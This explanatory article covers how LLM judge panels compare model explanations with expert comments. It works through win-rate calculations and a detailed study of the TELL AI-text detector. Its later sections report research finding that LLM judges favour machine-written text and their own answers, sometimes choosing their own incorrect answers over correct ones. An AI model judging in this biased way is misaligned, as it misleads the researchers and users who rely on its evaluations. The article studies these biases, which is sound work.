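# Blind comparison of model explanations with expert comments, judged by panels of language models

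## Why explanations are compared blind with what experts wrote

Blind comparison with expert comments tests whether a language model explains or criticises as well as a skilled person does. Researchers collect written accounts of the same piece of work from a model and a person, remove the names, and ask a judge which is better. The judges were people at first, but expert readers are scarce and slow, so large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now often do the judging. The result is usually a single figure, the percentage of comparisons that the model won.

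The method deals with explanations and critiques. An explanation is a written account of why a model or a person reached a verdict. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) illustrates the need for one with a professor who cannot defend an accusation at a hearing because the software returned "95% AI" for a student's essay without giving grounds. A critique is a written assessment of the strengths and faults of a piece of work, though usage varies. *CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023) includes the score or verdict in the critique, along with the reasons for it, while *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a statement of a flaw in an answer. An expert comment is an explanation or critique by a skilled human annotator that is compared with the model's.

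Suppose a student has written an essay in favour of closing the town library, and a judge receives three comments on it:

- Comment A: "The figure for falling visits in paragraph two has no source, and the whole case rests on it."
- Comment B: "You never count the people who go there to keep warm or use the internet."
- Comment C: "This is a clear and persuasive essay, though it would benefit from stronger evidence and a fuller treatment of opposing views."

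Two teachers wrote A and B, and a model wrote C. All three are candidates, the texts placed before the judge. Blinding is the removal of labels and other signs of who or what wrote each candidate. In a pairwise comparison the judge sees two candidates and picks one or declares a tie. In a listwise ranking the judge puts three or more in order, and the pairwise results follow from the order. If the judge ranks B first, C second and A third, the model has lost to one teacher and beaten the other. The win rate is the share of model-against-human comparisons that the model wins, and a tie counts as half:

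win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ comparisons

Here that is 1 out of 2, or 50%. The comparison between A and B is between two teachers, so it isn't counted.

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to choose between candidates, rank them or score them. A panel is several different LLM judges that assess the same candidates separately. If a second judge ranks the comments A, B, C, the model's win rate with that judge is zero. The panel win rate, the average over the judges, is then 25%.

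### No answer key

Unlike a multiple-choice exam, the library essay has no answer key. Comments A and B are both good, but they share hardly any content words, because one teacher criticized the weak statistic and the other the missing readers. A third might reasonably have criticized the conclusion.

The older way of grading text automatically still needs an answer key, so a researcher picks a human text as the reference and measures how closely the model's text resembles it. BLEU and ROUGE, which came out of research on translation and summarisation, count the words and word sequences that two texts share. Embedding scores turn each text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then measure how close the two lists are. If comment B were the reference, comment A would get a low word-overlap score even though nothing is wrong with comment A.

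Researchers had evidence by 2021 that such scores only weakly track people's opinions of explanations. *e-ViL* (2021) compared automatic metrics with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations of answers about images. The highest correlation was 0.293, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On one dataset, BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings, possibly because its questions allow more ways of explaining the same thing. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) also treated BLEU as a rough measure, and considered a learned metric, BLEURT, as a possible substitute for a user study.

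*Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what the scores measure instead. The team used 1,227 posts from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback, each with three critiques from other users. They scored nine models' critiques against the human ones, and the human ones against each other. On the embedding score, the human critiques reached 0.514 against each other, while the models reached between 0.594 and 0.649. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the models' critiques resemble human critiques more than human critiques resemble one another.

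Two checks contradict that reading. When the team asked one model, Gemma 4, for a few dozen words instead of an answer of any length, its ROUGE score on the same photographs rose from 0.101 to 0.163, above the human score of 0.147. The team then withheld the photographs and gave the models only the title and text of each post. Seeing the right picture had raised the embedding scores by only about 0.03 on average, so these scores do not mainly measure attention to the picture. Adding references does not solve the problem either, because the team had already scored each critique by its best match among three human ones.

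### Scores or comparisons

Without a reference, a judge can still score each candidate alone or compare candidates with each other. In absolute (or pointwise) scoring, the judge marks each candidate on a fixed scale, say 1 to 10, without seeing the others. It takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair: ten for ten candidates, rather than 45. It can also show that all the candidates are good or that all are poor, which a comparison cannot do.

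Scoring explanations one at a time lacks a common standard. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, point out that raters read the same scale differently. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that single scores may miss a subtle difference between two answers and may shift when researchers change the judge model.

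Comparison avoids some of these problems. The model's explanation and the expert's comment concern the same essay, so a difficult essay handicaps both. The expert comment also gives the result a reference point, which a score of "7.4 out of 10" lacks. People also seem to judge more consistently when they compare. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared ratings only within a side-by-side task, reasoning that people rate more consistently there than across tasks.

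The drawback is that a comparison can produce a winner when two responses are almost equally good. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs of responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well and asked four LLM judges which followed them better. Under absolute scoring, the two responses got identical marks in 85% to 93% of cases, but in pairwise comparison the same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. The team then took pairs of ordinary chatbot answers and had the losing answer rewritten to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. This flipped the verdict in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and 9% under absolute scoring.

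Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found something similar in two small OpenAI judges, which compared each of 29 deliberately close pairs of answers 50 times. The judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. They still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the repeated verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict.

Listwise ranking takes fewer calls and lets the judge see all the candidates at once. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), it is also a much harder task, and the order of presentation affects the result more. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced one candidate in a set of three, the judges reversed their order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the layout. Pairwise verdicts can also be inconsistent. In 8% to 11% of the cases that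 the team examined, the judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scores for instruction-following and correctness, where a judge has something definite to check. Comparison probably still makes sense for comments on an essay, because nobody has a scale for them that two judges could be trusted to apply the same way. But a win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner is, so a model that is slightly better than the expert every time gets the same 100% as one that is far better every time.

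### From human raters to LLM judges

Researchers measured win rates against human text before they used LLMs as judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and the one written by the post's author. A model trained on such choices won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43%. The team also found that its models had learned to write longer summaries, and that correcting for length reduced their advantage by about five points.

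Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) applied the head-to-head test to explanations in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. Given a question and its correct answer, crowdworkers compared two explanations of that answer, one from the model GPT-3 and one that another crowdworker had written for an existing dataset. Win rates depended on the opponent as well as the model. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-3 won about 86% of the time against a dataset known for ungrammatical explanations, but about 46% against another dataset, on a different task. The team worried that people might just be rewarding good grammar, so it ran a second study with separate ratings for seven qualities. GPT-3 did well on grammar and generality, but its explanations offered less new information than the human ones in two of the three datasets.

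Zheng and colleagues tested a model as the judge, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with each other in 81%. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Including them lowers agreement to 66% and 63%, respectively. The human judges, described as experts, were mostly graduate students judging chatbot answers, which is quite different from specialists judging expert comments. The finding still did a great deal to make LLM judges respectable. A year later, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed replacing the single judge with a panel of different models.

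Researchers also began to evaluate critiques themselves at about the same time. McAleese and colleagues, at OpenAI, showed programmers four critiques of the same code without revealing who or what had written them. On code with naturally occurring errors, the programmers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around fifty minutes on each critique. The team said that better human critics could be found.

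In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to evaluate critiques. One method they tested was pairwise choice, but only between two machine-written critiques. They left out pairs of human and machine critiques, which a win rate against experts depends on, because differences in writing style might be misleading.

Results from 2026 do not justify replacing human judges with language models in general. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges repeated a blinded evaluation by medical specialists and generally agreed with them on the best system, but not on the order of the rest. *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI systems for data analysis, found only a loose match between human and LLM rankings. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but the LLM judge did not.

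### Liked, correct or useful

A judge may prefer comment C to comment A even if C is incorrect or would not help the student write a better essay. Preference tests directly measure which comment the judge likes better, and they reflect correctness and helpfulness only as far as the judge considers them.

McAleese and colleagues describe two critiques of a faulty program that rank differently depending on the question asked. One identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other raises two trivial points, both true. A judge asked only which is better must decide how heavily to weigh the false claim, without stating that decision. The team therefore collected separate ratings for whether a critique covered the severe problems, whether it caught a particular known bug, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, along with an overall helpfulness rating. Zheng and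 colleagues had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure, and listed this as a limitation of their study.

To judge whether a critique is correct, its claims have to be checked one at a time. Sun and colleagues split a critique into the smallest statements that stand on their own. Precision is the share of those statements that are true. Recall is the share of the points in a reference critique that the critique also makes. If four of a critique's five statements are true and it covers three of the reference's six points, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.5. The combined score, F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is about 0.62. Precision does not depend on a reference critique, but recall does, so it can still give a low score to an equally good critique that makes different points.

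To measure whether an explanation is useful, a study has to give readers a task. Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries, and those who were given a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who weren't. This comparison didn't require anyone to judge which critique was nicer to read. Studies differ in what they mean by "helpful". In the labels that Saunders and colleagues collected, a helpful critique is one that identifies a genuine shortcoming, which is closer to correctness than to usefulness. The helpfulness rating used by McAleese and colleagues also takes style into account.

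Five LLM judges preferred the explanations from Creo and Ranganath's system to expert comments 72.3% of the time. Creo and Ranganath did not test whether a professor would make a fairer decision with one of those explanations.

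## One study in full: explanations of AI-text detection against five experts

The 72.3% figure comes from a study that Creo and Ranganath published in May 2026. Their system, TELL, predicts whether a person or a machine wrote a text and explains why. They compared its explanations with comments by five people who are unusually good at recognising AI writing. The appendices contain the prompts and one complete example, so a reader can follow the process from the comments to the final percentage.

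### The five experts

The human comments came from earlier research on whether people can recognise AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read 300 short non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications such as National Geographic and the New York Times. For each of those, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote a counterpart from the same title and subtitle. In two of the five batches of 60 articles, the team also tried to make the AI text harder to detect, by paraphrasing it in one batch and by giving the model a list of giveaways to avoid in the other.

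The search for experts began with five people who judged the same 60 articles. Four did about as well as chance, but the fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was right almost every time. To find more people like the fifth, Russell and colleagues recruited ten freelancers who had a background in writing or editing and often used language models. Each freelancer first judged five articles that at most two of the original readers had judged correctly. Anyone who got four right went on to the rest of the 60 and had to score at least 90%. Four of the ten passed both tests and joined the original high scorer to make up the five experts.

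"Expert" here therefore means someone who detects AI text accurately. Nobody tested how well the experts explained their verdicts, although most write or edit for a living.

For each article, an expert judged whether a human or an AI wrote it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages they used as clues and wrote about a paragraph of explanation. The guidelines asked them to explain both their choice and their confidence, and let them refer to the highlighted clues, intuition or anything else they knew. They earned $2 per article and completed eight to twelve an hour, or one every five to seven and a half minutes. The human critics in OpenAI's study of code critiques spent around fifty minutes on each critique.

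The experts' majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, a piece by o1-pro. Their individual error rates work out to about 140 wrong verdicts out of 1,500, and one expert accounts for 64 of those. That expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and missed 55 of the 60 articles that o1-pro had written. The experts explained their wrong verdicts too, so they argued for the wrong answer in roughly one comment in eleven.

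The experts also noticed different things from one another, as the two teachers did with the library essay. Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, but one expert kept spotting names that models often give to invented people, and another often commented on whether the quotations sounded natural.

### The detector

Most detectors return a score, whereas TELL copies out the text and marks short passages in it, each with a label ("AI" or "human"), a reason and a number for the strength of the evidence. It ends with an overall verdict and a reason for it. Creo and Ranganath tried it on a paragraph that describes Berlin as the capital of France and Aldi as a French supermarket. TELL returned 89% AI, with notes that Aldi is German and that France doesn't border Hungary.

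Creo and Ranganath started with GPT-OSS 120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, and first trained it on annotated text. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, wrote annotations for up to 2,000 examples from an existing collection of human texts and AI-edited versions. A further 316 examples came from the experts' comments on 100 of the 300 articles. Creo and Ranganath then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training makes responses like the better ones more likely. The rewards depended on the label and on how credible another language model rated the explanation.

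TELL is a good but fallible detector. On 5,000 test texts it reached an AUROC of 0.927, meaning a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text about 93% of the time. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it catches 63.8% of AI texts. Its lead in AUROC over the next two detectors was not statistically significant. Creo and Ranganath base their case for TELL on its explanations rather than its accuracy. They argue that every detector fails sometimes, and that a user who can read the reasons can more easily notice when it does.

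### Six candidates for each article

The test set was the 200 articles not used in training. TELL wrote one explanation for each article, and these were compared with the five experts' comments on the same articles, 1,000 comments in all. TELL's training data included the same experts' comments on other articles.

Creo and Ranganath worried that LLM judges prefer polished, machine-sounding prose, so they had the human comments rewritten by the same model they had used for TELL. They gave the model a sample explanation and instructed it to match the sample's voice and cadence. It was supposed to change only wording, tone and sentence flow, and keep the factual claims, evidence and verdict. It didn't always keep the claims intact. In the published example, it changed "professors" to "instructors".

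Each judge then received the article and six candidates in random order, labelled A1 to A6, and ranked all six. The judges were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma 4 26B and Nemotron 3 Super. Five judges and 200 articles make 1,000 rankings, each with five comparisons between TELL and an expert.

The published example concerns a magazine article on whether human language began with hand gestures. A person wrote the article, and all six candidates said so. TELL's entry is a single paragraph about the whole article, without the notes on individual passages. It mentions the casual opening, an aside about recording devices, the idiom "leg up" and a repeated sentence. The judge ranked it first. The longest expert comment, which also quotes from the article, came second. The expert comment ranked fifth said only that the usual AI words were missing and the vocabulary was wider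 than usual.

That ranking seems fair, since the fifth-placed comment would fit thousands of human articles. But Creo and Ranganath left expert comments shorter than 50 words out of their training data, because these might not contain enough information to build an annotation on. They describe no such filter for the comparison, and three of the five original comments in the example are under 50 words. So at least some of TELL's wins were against comments that its developers would have considered too short to train on.

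The judge also didn't see the experts' highlighting. The experts wrote their explanations knowing that they had already marked the relevant passages, and one comment in the example refers to a "highlighted sentence" of 40 words. The judge had to guess which sentence that was. TELL's notes on individual passages were missing too, but its paragraph makes sense without them. The missing highlights probably hurt the experts on any criterion that rewards specific evidence, though nobody has measured how much.

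### From a rank to a win rate

A judge produces a ranking, and the win rate follows from TELL's place in it. If TELL has rank r, then r − 1 candidates are above it, all of them human. There are five human comments, so TELL has beaten 5 − (r − 1) of them, or 6 − r. For one article and one judge:

document win rate = (6 − r) ÷ 5

First place gives a win rate of 100%, second 80%, third 60%, and so on down to 0% for sixth. If a judge ranked at random, TELL's average rank would be 3.5 and its win rate 50%. Creo and Ranganath required the judges to give every candidate a different rank, so there should have been no ties.

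Suppose the five judges rank TELL's explanation of one article first, first, second, third and third. The document win rates are then 100%, 100%, 80%, 60% and 60%, and the panel's figure for that article is 80%. The headline result is the average of these panel figures over the 200 articles. Because the formula is linear, we can also calculate TELL's average rank with a judge from that judge's win rate.

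| Judge | Developer | Win rate | 95% interval | Average rank of TELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | 78.3% | 73.9–82.4% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 75.3% | 70.8–79.5% | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 74.1% | 69.5–78.4% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Google | 67.5% | 62.6–72.1% | 2.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 66.3% | 61.5–70.8% | 2.7 |
| **Panel** | | **72.3%** | **68.3–76.2%** | **2.4** |

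All five judges ranked TELL well above the middle of the ranking. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, is also the model TELL is built on, but three of the others don't come from OpenAI. TELL's highest and lowest win rates across the judges were 12 points apart.

Creo and Ranganath calculated the intervals by drawing 200 articles at random from their 200, allowing repeats, and recalculating the win rate. They did this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. The panel's interval of 68.3% to 76.2% is well above 50%, as their significance tests confirm. It indicates how much the win rate might change with a different sample of similar articles, but not with different judges or experts, because every recalculation used the same five of each.

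The 72.3% figure is roughly TELL's chance of beating one of the five experts picked at random, not the share of articles on which it gave the best explanation. TELL could have reached that average by ranking first 72.3% of the time and last otherwise, or by always ranking second or third. Beating the best expert comment on each article would be a much harder test, and arguably a more natural one for judging whether the system can replace a good expert.

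Along with each rank, the judges gave a quality score between 0 and 1, which is not used in the win rate. In the published example, TELL scored 0.86, the second-placed comment 0.74 and the last one 0.08. TELL's narrow lead over the second comment and its wide lead over the last each count as one win out of five.

### What the judges were asked

In the abstract, Creo and Ranganath report a high win rate on "concreteness, falsifiability, coherence, plausibility and grounding". That could easily pass for five separate measurements. In Appendix F, on the other hand, they write that each judge ranked the candidates from most to least convincing. The prompt in Appendix B shows how the two descriptions fit together. The judge gave one ranking, by how convincing the evidence and explanation were, and had five criteria to consider:

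- **Concreteness:** the explanation points to details that are specific to this document.
- **Falsifiability:** a sceptical reader could check the claim in the document, and the explanation gives a reason why the evidence supports it.
- **Coherence:** the evidence supports the explanation's own verdict and doesn't contradict it.
- **Plausibility:** a short observation can beat a polished checklist if it picks out something decisive.
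- **Grounding:** the explanation fits the document's genre and situation, and what is generally known about the world.

The prompt doesn't weight the five criteria or ask for a separate score on each. TELL's 72.3% is therefore a win rate for being convincing overall, as judged by models that had read the criteria. It doesn't show that TELL beat the experts on every criterion. TELL could have got the same result mainly by being more concrete, even if the experts did better on plausibility.

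The judges had the full document. Without it, they could not have told real details from invented ones, and the falsifiability criterion would have been meaningless. It is harder to know whether they checked the candidates' claims against the document, because they were told to return only the ranking and scores, without reasons. The published example does include a short rationale, so it may have come from a different version of the prompt.

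Creo and Ranganath did not give the judges the true label and told them not to assume one. Under the coherence criterion, the judges considered only whether the evidence supports the explanation's own verdict. An explanation of a wrong verdict could therefore win, and no later step in the calculation would remove that win. For example, if four experts correctly attribute an o1-pro article to AI, but TELL calls it human and supports this with well-chosen quotations, a judge can still rank TELL's explanation first, and TELL's win rate for that article is 100%.

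The same rule can help the experts. If they were wrong as often on these 200 articles as on all 300, they argued for the wrong verdict in about 93 of the 1,000 comments, and some of those comments may have beaten a correct explanation from TELL. Creo and Ranganath do not report how often TELL's own verdict was right on the 200 articles, or how its win rate differed between right and wrong verdicts. They could easily have calculated both, since Russell and colleagues knew who or what had written every article.

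There are reasonable arguments for withholding the answer. The professor with a suspicious essay doesn't know who wrote it either, and an explanation is supposed to help someone in that position. A judge who knew the label might also just reward the candidates that got it right, which would make the study another test of accuracy. But a persuasive explanation can make a mistake worse. A student may find it harder to fight a false accusation backed by five specific reasons than one backed only by a score of "95% AI". Creo and Ranganath cite research in which explanations "anchored" people to a model's answer even when it was wrong, and they tried to limit this by focusing the explanations on evidence that users can check.

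A judge that isn't given the label can also form its own opinion about whether an article is human-written, and may then find candidates who agree with it more convincing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the strongest general-purpose models now match specialised detectors of AI text with only a simple prompt, and can explain their verdicts, though the models on TELL's panel were mostly smaller and cheaper.

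### The missing human judges

Anyone can download the code and the experts' comments to rerun the comparison. However, the example command on the project's code page, *TELL*, uses a single judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, which was not on the paper's panel and had rated TELL's explanations during training. To reproduce the panel figure, a researcher has to run the command with each of the five panel judges and average the results.

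No person judged any of the explanations. Creo and Ranganath write in their limitations section that human evaluation "would be ideal" but that they could not afford it. They chose five different models to get a range of perspectives, and they hope others will repeat the test with people.

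## How a single language-model judge favours machine-written text

Only language models judged the explanations in the TELL study, so its 72.3% result may partly reflect a bias towards machine-written text. A judge with that bias can favour a model's explanation over an expert's even when the model's is no better. Researchers have measured several biases of this kind, some much larger than others.

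### Machine prose in general

The clearest evidence comes from adverts, abstracts and film plots rather than explanations. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed language models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a model, and asked them to recommend one as if the descriptions were of two different products, papers or films. Neither description carried an author's name. The team used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote the machine versions and also acted as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

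The team tried to keep the content equal. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's text to a bare list of features, and the models wrote their adverts from that list. For the papers, the models received the full text without its abstract, along with a word limit, because they otherwise wrote two to three times as much as the scientists. Content was least controlled for the films, where the models got only a title and a year and had to supply the plot from memory.

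A judge may choose the machine version because it is better written, rather than out of bias. So the team also had 13 research assistants make the same kind of choice, again without knowing who or what had written each text. The team counted as bias only how much more often the models chose machine text than the assistants did.

| Item | Model that wrote the text | People chose the machine text | LLMs chose the machine text |
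|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models and people is 53 points for GPT-4's adverts, 17 for its abstracts and 12 for its film summaries. There is no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries. A comment on an essay is probably more like an abstract than an advert, so the smaller gaps may be the better guide for explanations.

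Laurito and colleagues treat human preferences as a plausible upper limit on the machine text's real advantage, which assumes that the assistants noticed whatever was really better about it. That seems right for adverts, which exist to persuade people. It is less convincing for abstracts, because assistants recruited through an online job board might not notice that one abstract reports a paper's method more accurately. The assistants could also say that they had no preference, whereas the prompts told the models to choose, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The team calls the human test preliminary, and it used only six assistants per type of item. Even so, an unusual group of six is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points.

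### The judge's own prose

A judge may also favour text that it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) calls this "self-preference", and calls the ability to tell one's own text from that of people or other models "self-recognition". A model can show self-preference without self-recognition. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that models preferred résumés they had generated to ones that people had written.

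A judge's preference for its own text is a bias only if it is stronger than the text deserves. A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this possibility on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer is known. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the team looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own solution to a maths problem, that solution was correct 96.6% of the time.

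The same model did much worse on the problems it had got wrong, preferring its own incorrect solution to another model's correct one in 86% of cases, and in 73% on factual questions. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference and found more of it in stronger models, although these gave fewer wrong answers.

Even that figure can mislead. A judge that couldn't solve a problem will probably struggle to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote the other one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They kept the question and the better answer, but replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. The self-preference that remains is:

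chance of choosing its own inferior answer − chance of choosing another model's inferior answer

On the maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, the first term averaged 54.1% and the difference was 20 points, though these figures come from only 20 problems. Across 37,448 comparisons in reruns of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In one of the four, the summarisation experiment from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own weaker summaries than other models' weaker ones.

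### Equally good answers

Explanations have no answer key, so researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three unrelated models as "gold judges" and counted a judge's disagreements with them as bias. This is reasonable for comparing two models, but when one candidate is human, the gold judges may themselves favour machine-written text, and the method would then count that preference as correct.

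Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also used models to measure quality, but only to find answers about equally good. Twenty models answered the same 100 requests, such as one for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the team treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. As a check, three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, most of them hard to separate. Their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs.

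Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs in both orders, and the team recorded how often a model chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, the team took pairs in which the judge had written neither answer, designated one of the two, and recorded how often the judge chose that one both times. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of about 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with 19.3% against 42.2%, or minus 23 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three had a self-preference close to zero. Seven of the 20 have figures that don't mean much, because they failed a basic competence test that required them to pick the better of two clearly unequal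 answers at least 80% of the time.

Subtracting the baseline can't completely remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for longer answers, though Yang and colleagues write that it does. If a judge likes long answers, that preference cancels out of the baseline, because when the judge compares two other models, the designated answer should be the shorter one about as often as the longer one. But if the judge also writes long answers, it will keep choosing its own, and the subtraction leaves those wins in the result. Most judges may have liked the style of LongCat's answers but not the style of Claude's.

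### A shared preference

To tell a judge's preference for itself from a style that every judge likes, a researcher has to see how other judges treat the same text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, did this with the data from the advert, abstract and film experiments. Because the same five models wrote and judged, the results for each type of item form a grid of 25 cells, one for every combination of writer and judge. Each cell holds the share of comparisons in which that judge chose that writer's text over the human one. Żatuchin modelled it as:

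share = overall average + writer effect + judge effect + own-text premium + noise

The writer effect accounts for text that all the judges favour, and the judge effect accounts for a judge that favours all machine text. The own-text premium applies only to the five cells where the writer and judge are the same model. In a complete grid, it equals the average of those five cells minus the average of the other twenty.

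For products, the two averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. The premium was −1.0 points for abstracts and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may well be zero. The design would have detected a true premium of five points 97% of the time. But all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the result bears on its business. The five models also date from 2024 or earlier.

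These results are easier to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' than they seem. The 20 self-preference figures in that study average less than two points, close to Żatuchin's premium, even though the figures for individual models are far from zero. Żatuchin's premium is also an average, over five models, so a few of them may favour themselves while a few do the opposite. Yang and colleagues also compared models only with one another, so Claude's tendency to choose other models' answers over its own doesn't show whether it would choose a person's.

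In a comparison with experts, the judges' shared preference for machine-written text is a bigger worry than a judge's preference for its own writing. Keeping a model from judging its own explanations is sensible, but all the other judges may still favour machine-written text. In the TELL study, GPT-OSS 120B, the model that TELL is built on, gave TELL a win rate only about two points above the average of the other four judges. That isn't a clean test of self-preference, because GPT-OSS 120B had also rewritten the expert comments.

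### Recognition or familiarity

A judge that favours its own text may do so because it recognises the text or because the wording is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each successive word of a text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested rated low-perplexity text higher, including text they hadn't written. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a preference for familiar wording would look like self-preference.

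The familiarity account is attractive because it could also explain the shared preference. Models learn from much of the same material, so they may predict one another's prose more easily than a person's. On this account, a judge could favour machine-written text without identifying who or what wrote it.

But familiarity doesn't fully explain the preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge chose between answers in English and Chinese, and its preference correlated only weakly with the difference in perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4). The judge also favoured English when the difference in perplexity was held constant. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested for self-preference among texts that were all highly familiar to the judge. Its measure, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.03 for health questions but 1.48 for programming. Familiarity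 might therefore account for nearly all of the effect in health but much less of it in programming.

The same study asked judges whether they had written each text. In programming, self-preference reached 1.88 for texts that a judge correctly identified as its own, and was lower for those it failed to recognise. This supports the view that judges favour their own texts because they recognise them, but doesn't settle it. The texts a model recognises are probably the most typical of its style, and it might favour the style alone.

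### Formatting and length

Some biases do not depend on who wrote the text. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured them by building pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, so that a fair judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the feature, minus the share in which it prefers the one without. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge always prefers the answer with the feature. If there are no ties, a score of 0.76 means the judge preferred that answer 88% of the time.

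The style test compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. The length test compared an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long, which another model had padded without adding facts.

| Judge | Style bias (towards markdown) | Length bias (towards longer text) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
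| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown might be easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the style pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators provide only a rough check, though the gap is large for most of the judges.

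The direction of length bias varies by judge. Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the short ones. Claude doesn't seem to undervalue detail, because when Soumik cut complete answers down to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order, was at most 0.04. But Soumik measured it with two identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict, and order may matter more when the texts differ.

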